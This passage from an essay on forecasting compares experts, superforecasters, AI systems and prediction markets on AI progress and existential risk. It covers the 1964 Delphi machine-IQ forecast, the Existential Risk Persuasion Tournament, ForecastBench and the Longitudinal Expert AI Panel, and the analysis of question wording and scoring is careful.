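These results cast doubt on Delphi's assumption that a panel should consist of experts. Penn Today reports that the superforecasters' combined forecasts beat those of the US intelligence community by about 30%. But the superforecasters were scored, worked in teams and had their forecasts combined by a tuned algorithm, so that figure doesn't isolate the effect of expertise.

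The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a more direct comparison. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the stages. Participants first forecast on their own, then debated online in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists. The organizers then merged each superforecaster group with a specialist group for a second debate, after which members again submitted individual forecasts.

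Much of this resembles Helmer's Delphi method. In both, people give their own estimates before hearing from the group, exchange reasons, revise, and never have to agree on a joint answer. The tournament differed in that participants argued with one another directly instead of reading an organizer's summary, the organizers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument, and they deliberately mixed experts with outsiders.

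Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion between specialists and superforecasters, neither group had materially changed the other's forecasts. Specialists were more pessimistic, above all about the long-run threat from AI. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe, including extinction, the medians were 20% and 9%.

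This is the opposite of what happened at RAND, where estimates converged after participants saw a median once. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them soon. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried others were. It may also be that neither side had a fact that would settle the matter. A student guessing the number of telephones in Africa also has much less invested in the answer than someone who works on AI risk.

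When experts and good general forecasters disagree this much, Delphi's median depends largely on who is invited. If ten specialists all said 6% and nine superforecasters all said 1%, the median would be 6%. Replacing one specialist with a tenth superforecaster would lower it to 1%, although nobody had changed their mind.

### How the forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute published a report on the forecasts' accuracy that September, which its article *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarizes. Superforecasters and specialists working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, well within what chance could produce. Educated members of the public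 did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants in both groups failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, enough to slightly beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

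| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These results favor the specialists, but perhaps only modestly. Specialists gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did, and the ratios for the other three outcomes are 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2. The four outcomes are far from independent, because they all reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected. If they amount to one test, the evidence favors the specialists' forecasts by roughly 2 to 1 or 4 to 1, rather than the 65 to 1 you would get by multiplying the ratios as if the outcomes were independent.

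The climate questions are a further reason for caution. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, and the specialists were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from specialists. Machines captured 0.01 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. Specialists may expect faster progress in whatever they study, which happened to make their AI forecasts more accurate.

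### Where AI forecasters stand

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores AI systems on forecasting questions generated from data series, such as stock prices, and on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In summer 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Comparing the best system, from Cassi AI, with the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which is too high to be good evidence that the two differed. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the values were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't show that the systems and superforecasters are equally accurate, and the institute claimed only "likely" parity.

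Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project and sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. The institute has to estimate statistically how those people would have done on later questions, and it acknowledges that the estimate becomes less reliable with time. The company has a commercial interest, but its objection is sound. The Good Judgment Project's own experiments showed that working in teams and updating often accounted for much of superforecasters' accuracy. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

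Good Judgment also suspected the systems of copying market prices. In an earlier test, the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was given. According to *The copier line*, a critique of the benchmark, 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price available to them, and none demonstrably beat it. A system that repeated the price would therefore rank near the top. Equal scores for people and machines on those questions may mean only that both stay close to the market price.

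Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by having its professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same new questions each season in its FutureEval series. Metaculus reported that the spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (December 2026) reported a statistical tie in the next round, on questions from May to August, with ten professionals leading a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. Wilson reported a similarly small gap in spring 2026, down from 20 points in spring 2025. On this logarithmic scale, a 20-point lead on yes-or-no questions means giving the true outcome about 1.22 times as much probability as the other team, on average, while a 0.26-point lead means about 1.003 times as much. Good Judgment had cited the professionals' large lead in Metaculus's earlier quarterly contests as a point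 in humans' favor, while noting that the questions were all short-term.

### From months to decades

Half of the Good Judgment Project's questions were open for less than 82 days. A forecast for 2050 covers a period about a hundred times as long. Even within those few months, accuracy depended heavily on how far ahead people were forecasting. In the project's second year, forecasters who worked alone and without training scored 0.46 in a question's first week, little better than always answering 50%.

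Some of the skills that tournaments measure should carry over to long-range forecasts. People who start from how often similar events have happened, and who don't say 100% without good reason, will probably do better at any range. Scoring also filters out careless forecasters. But tournaments reward following the news and revising often, which is little help to someone asked only once, today, about 2060. Superforecasters had a large lead in the first week of a question, so quick updating is not their only skill. Nobody has measured how well their other skills work for forecasts decades ahead.

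The most direct evidence comes from the 2022 tournament, where the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about risks by 2100. The most accurate quarter of participants did not lean toward either the worried or the unworried camp, so an organizer could not have settled the argument about AI by listening only to them.

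Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, anticipated the difficulty before the tournament began. Feedback on long-range questions arrives too late for forecasters to learn from it, and short-range questions whose answers bear on the long-range ones are hard to find. An AI winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad would be good evidence about how fast AI is improving, but much weaker evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, since people who agree about the first can disagree completely about the second.

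The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. The answer will test forecasts made eight years ahead, but the two groups disagreed most about 2100.

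## Forecasts of machine intelligence from 1964 to 2026

At least one long-range forecast of machine intelligence is old enough to check. Gordon and Helmer (1964) sought to forecast developments up to fifty years ahead in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Roughly half of the 82 worked or consulted for RAND. The respondents formed six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and each round drew an average of 14 or 15 completed questionnaires per panel.

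On the panels that forecast when new technologies would arrive, panelists first suggested developments that might happen. In the second round, they spread each development's probability over a series of periods, and Gordon and Helmer used these estimates to work out the year by which each panelist thought it had a 50% chance of happening. In the third round, panelists saw the majority's view, and those who disagreed had to explain why. The fourth questionnaire also gave panelists the minority's reasons.

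### The machine with an IQ above 150

In its second questionnaire, the automation panel estimated when computers would become the most significant intelligence on Earth. The upper quartile of the answers was "never". The science panel considered almost the same event and agreed that it was at least decades away.

Gordon and Helmer then replaced the automation panel's item with one about a machine that "comprehends" standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median forecast was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. For the last round, they explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000.

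Gordon and Helmer offered this as an example of how clearer wording can bring agreement, but between rounds the panelists also saw the majority's view, some people joined or left, and two months passed. The third-round dates may also reflect an easier event rather than a change of mind, because a machine could score 150 on a test without becoming the most significant intelligence on Earth. Giving half the panel the old wording and half the new would have separated the effect of wording from that of feedback, though only roughly with so few people. Gordon and Helmer admitted that for other reworded items they could only guess why the answers had changed.

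The last-round range was also narrow by the study's own standards. If the median date for an event was x years ahead, the quartiles fell on average at about two thirds of x and five thirds of x. The year 1990 was 26 years ahead, so the usual quartiles would have been

1964 + (2/3 × 26) ≈ 1981 and 1964 + (5/3 × 26) ≈ 2007.

That is a range of 26 years, compared with the panel's 16.

### When it happened

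*What AI scores while we can still keep score* rates AI's mathematics by how few people could match it. It explains that IQ scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 150 is 3.33 standard deviations above the mean, and about one person in 2,300 reaches it. Scores that high are imprecise because test makers have few such people to calibrate against. A language model may also have seen a published test and its answers during training.

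For these reasons nobody can date the event exactly, but 2025 or 2026 is a reasonable estimate, because AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 and solved famous open problems in 2026. The date might be a little later under a strict test with unfamiliar diagrams.

On that estimate, the event took more than twice as long as the panel's final median implied. The third-round range, which ended in 2025, just about reached it, but the final range ended a quarter of a century too early. The panel therefore became less accurate in the last round even as its members came closer to agreement. This was worse than the overconvergence in RAND's student experiments, where medians tended to improve. However, this is only one item, so it can't show how often the same thing happens to experts.

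The panel's optimism was common at the time. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early AI forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reports that the mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosive development in science around 1978. By 1970 Good had moved his estimate for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% after 2022. By comparison, three quarters of the Delphi panel's final answers were no later than 2000. Human-level intelligence is a harder target than an IQ test, which may explain much of the difference.

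The 1964 panels were not too optimistic about everything. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a retrospective for RAND, Bauman (2020) credits them with foreseeing artificial organs and automatic translation. The panels expected a world population of 8 billion by 2100, but it was already 7.8 billion in 2020.

### What Gordon and Helmer thought had gone wrong

Gordon and Helmer criticized their own study at length. They thought that perhaps most of their questions were ambiguous, that panel membership had changed too much, and that answers from less informed panelists had diluted those of the real experts. They suggested asking panelists to rate their own competence, but this did poorly when Dalkey later tried it with students.

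Some critics objected that reporting the median hides the view of an outlier who may be right. Gordon and Helmer replied that this was partly true of their study but not of Delphi itself. In a proper Delphi exercise, dissenters give their reasons, and the panel rejects an unusual view only if its holder fails to justify it. They conceded that they should have pressed harder for reasons and let the panel criticize those reasons, even if that took another round.

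Their reply assumes that panelists will recognize a good argument. On the machine-IQ item, the panelists who gave the latest dates were the most accurate, yet the upper quartile fell from 2025 to 2000. Those panelists may have changed their minds, read the clarified wording as describing an easier task, or left the panel.

One panelist raised a different problem, that announcing a forecast can change the outcome. A forecast of early AGI, for example, might attract investment that brings AGI sooner. Gordon and Helmer answered that a forecast can be consistent even if it influences events. Let f(x) be the probability of an event after the panel announces a probability of x. If f is continuous, f(x) = x for at least one value of x. If f(x) = 0.2 + 0.5x, for instance, announcing 40% produces a probability of 40%. A panelist may still be tempted to skew an answer to bring about a preferred future.

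### Metaculus and the Mensa test

The closest modern counterpart to the 1964 item is Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve a 98th percentile score or higher* (2020), which is about admission tests for Mensa, a society for people with high IQs. The 98th percentile corresponds to an IQ of about 131, a much lower threshold than Gordon and Helmer's. In March 2025 the median forecast was 3 December 2025. By July it had moved to 26 January 2026, with quartiles of November 2024 and January 2028, and the question was still open.

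In July 2025 the lower quartile of the forecast was a date eight months earlier. Some forecasters may have failed to update, or they may have expected Metaculus to rule that an earlier score counted. In the second case, the forecast would partly be a guess about what counts as taking a Mensa test.

Metaculus' *When will the first AI model exceed 130 IQ* (2025) has nearly the same threshold but requires a test that was not in the model's training data. In October 2025 its ten forecasters estimated that a model would pass the threshold in April 2026. These dates are far more precise than the 1964 panel's, but their forecasters were looking a few months or years ahead, when AI was already close to the threshold.

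### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Researchers still use Delphi to study AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review of 13 Delphi studies of AI from 2014 to 2024, on subjects including health care and manufacturing. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, resembles Delphi in surveying the same experts repeatedly. It began in June 2025 and surveys computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote over 460,000 words explaining their answers. Most surveys contain new questions, so LEAP is closer to a long-running poll than to Helmer's cycle of feedback and revision.

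The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports survey results from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, experts expect it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

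It would be a mistake to read 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not, because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Combining the medians gives a rough overall probability:

| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 25% = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 50% = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 75% = 60% |

The overall probability reaches 50% around 2057, but this date is approximate because the median answers to two questions may come from different people.

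Forecast dates for AGI also depend heavily on the definition. One Metaculus question requires a single system whose tasks include passing a Turing test (persuading judges in conversation that it is human) and scoring at the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics after training on fewer than ten SAT exams. A typical college graduate could meet that question's requirements but no human could meet LEAP's, so an early date on the Metaculus question and a late one from LEAP could both be right.

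The question the Institute's article repeated from 2025 was about AI's impact by 2040, although the article's title suggests it was about the date of AGI. Panelists rated the impact on a scale on which 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) points out that a group's forecast can change solely because different people are answering, which is why following the same people matters. It also records that the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026.

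Some of LEAP's short-range forecasts have already proved too cautious. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 33% of the hard problems on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That score represents 5 of 15 problems, so the jump is less dramatic than the percentage suggests.

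In spring 2026 the experts also forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

### How LEAP's wording caused trouble

In LEAP's AGI question, the panel decides whether AGI exists. That gives a vague event a clear resolution, but it is open to Sackman's old objection to letting pooled opinion decide whether forecasts have come true.

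A similar question caused a misunderstanding in 2025. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) quotes the wording, which asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of progress. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which readers could easily mistake for a 23% chance of rapid progress. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid, would also answer 23%. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute reworded the result after critics pointed out the problem.

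Another objection in the critique was that even the "slow" scenario described something close to AGI. Panelists who expected less had no option that fitted their view.

### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. Only one had been solved when LEAP asked in August and September 2025 whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" another. In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled one of the remaining six, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

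In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less. The optimists often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said his company was close to solving one of the problems. One expert quoted the Clay Institute's president, who thought AI was very far from contributing anything serious to solving them.

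The site Manifold hosted a similar play-money market, *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* Metaculus showed the medians of two related questions beside isinlor's *Next Millenium Prize Problem Solved by AI* (2020).

| Forecasters | Date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | Aug–Sep 2025 | AI solves a problem or substantially assists | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 |
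| Manifold traders | July 2025 | A single AI system produces an accepted proof | 31% before 2030 |
| Metaculus | Nov 2025 | Anyone solves the next problem | Median September 2031 |
| Metaculus | Nov 2025 | AI solves one independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Median June 2035 |

The two Metaculus medians are nearly four years apart, presumably in large part because one question has stricter wording. Wording doesn't explain all the differences between the forecasts, since Manifold's traders gave a demanding version of the event a higher probability than LEAP's experts gave a looser one. Every group gave its version less than a 50% chance of happening before 2030. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in 2026, but an AI-assisted proof does not necessarily satisfy the strictest wording.

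The scores of LEAP's forecasts depend on what counts as a solution. If a correct proof that AI helped to produce is enough, the event has happened and the 10% forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.81. But Clay's rules require at least two years between publication and a prize, which several panelists thought made the 2027 date almost impossible. If Clay must also award the prize, the 2027 forecast will resolve as "no" and the later ones could still resolve as "yes".

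Panelists also disagreed about what "substantially assist" meant. Some counted any meaningful acceleration of human work, while one pointed out that the criteria required a contribution "likely not producible without AI". The median of 10% therefore depends on panelists' beliefs about both mathematics and the rules, and a low answer may reflect either.

### Why long-dated markets mislead

A market on AGI by a distant date has a further problem, even if its wording is perfect. At 4% interest, a certain dollar in ten years is worth

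1 / 1.04¹⁰ ≈ $0.68

today. Suppose an exchange pays no interest on the money traders tie up, and an event has a 90% chance of happening within ten years. A "yes" contract that pays $1 is then worth only 0.9 × 68 ≈ 61 cents today. A "no" contract is worth 0.1 × 68 ≈ 7 cents, so nobody with the right probability would bet against the event until "yes" cost more than 93 cents. Anywhere between 61 and 93 cents, people who know the true odds have no reason to trade.

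For an event with a 50% chance, the price could be anywhere from 34 to 66 cents. Traders with strong opinions or unusual patience may set it, and better-informed people will not trade to correct it. An exchange could prevent this by paying market interest on stakes. Play money earns no interest elsewhere, but traders who stake it still can't use it on questions that resolve sooner.

Even if it pays interest, a prediction market can't measure the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect on "yes". The contract is worthless to a trader however likely extinction is, so a price near zero wouldn't be evidence of how large the risk is. Markets on AGI have a milder version of this problem. Someone who expects AGI to make everyone rich, or money useless, has little reason to buy a contract that pays out only in that future. Delphi panels and LEAP avoid this particular distortion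 because their members don't need to collect a payment for their answers to count.
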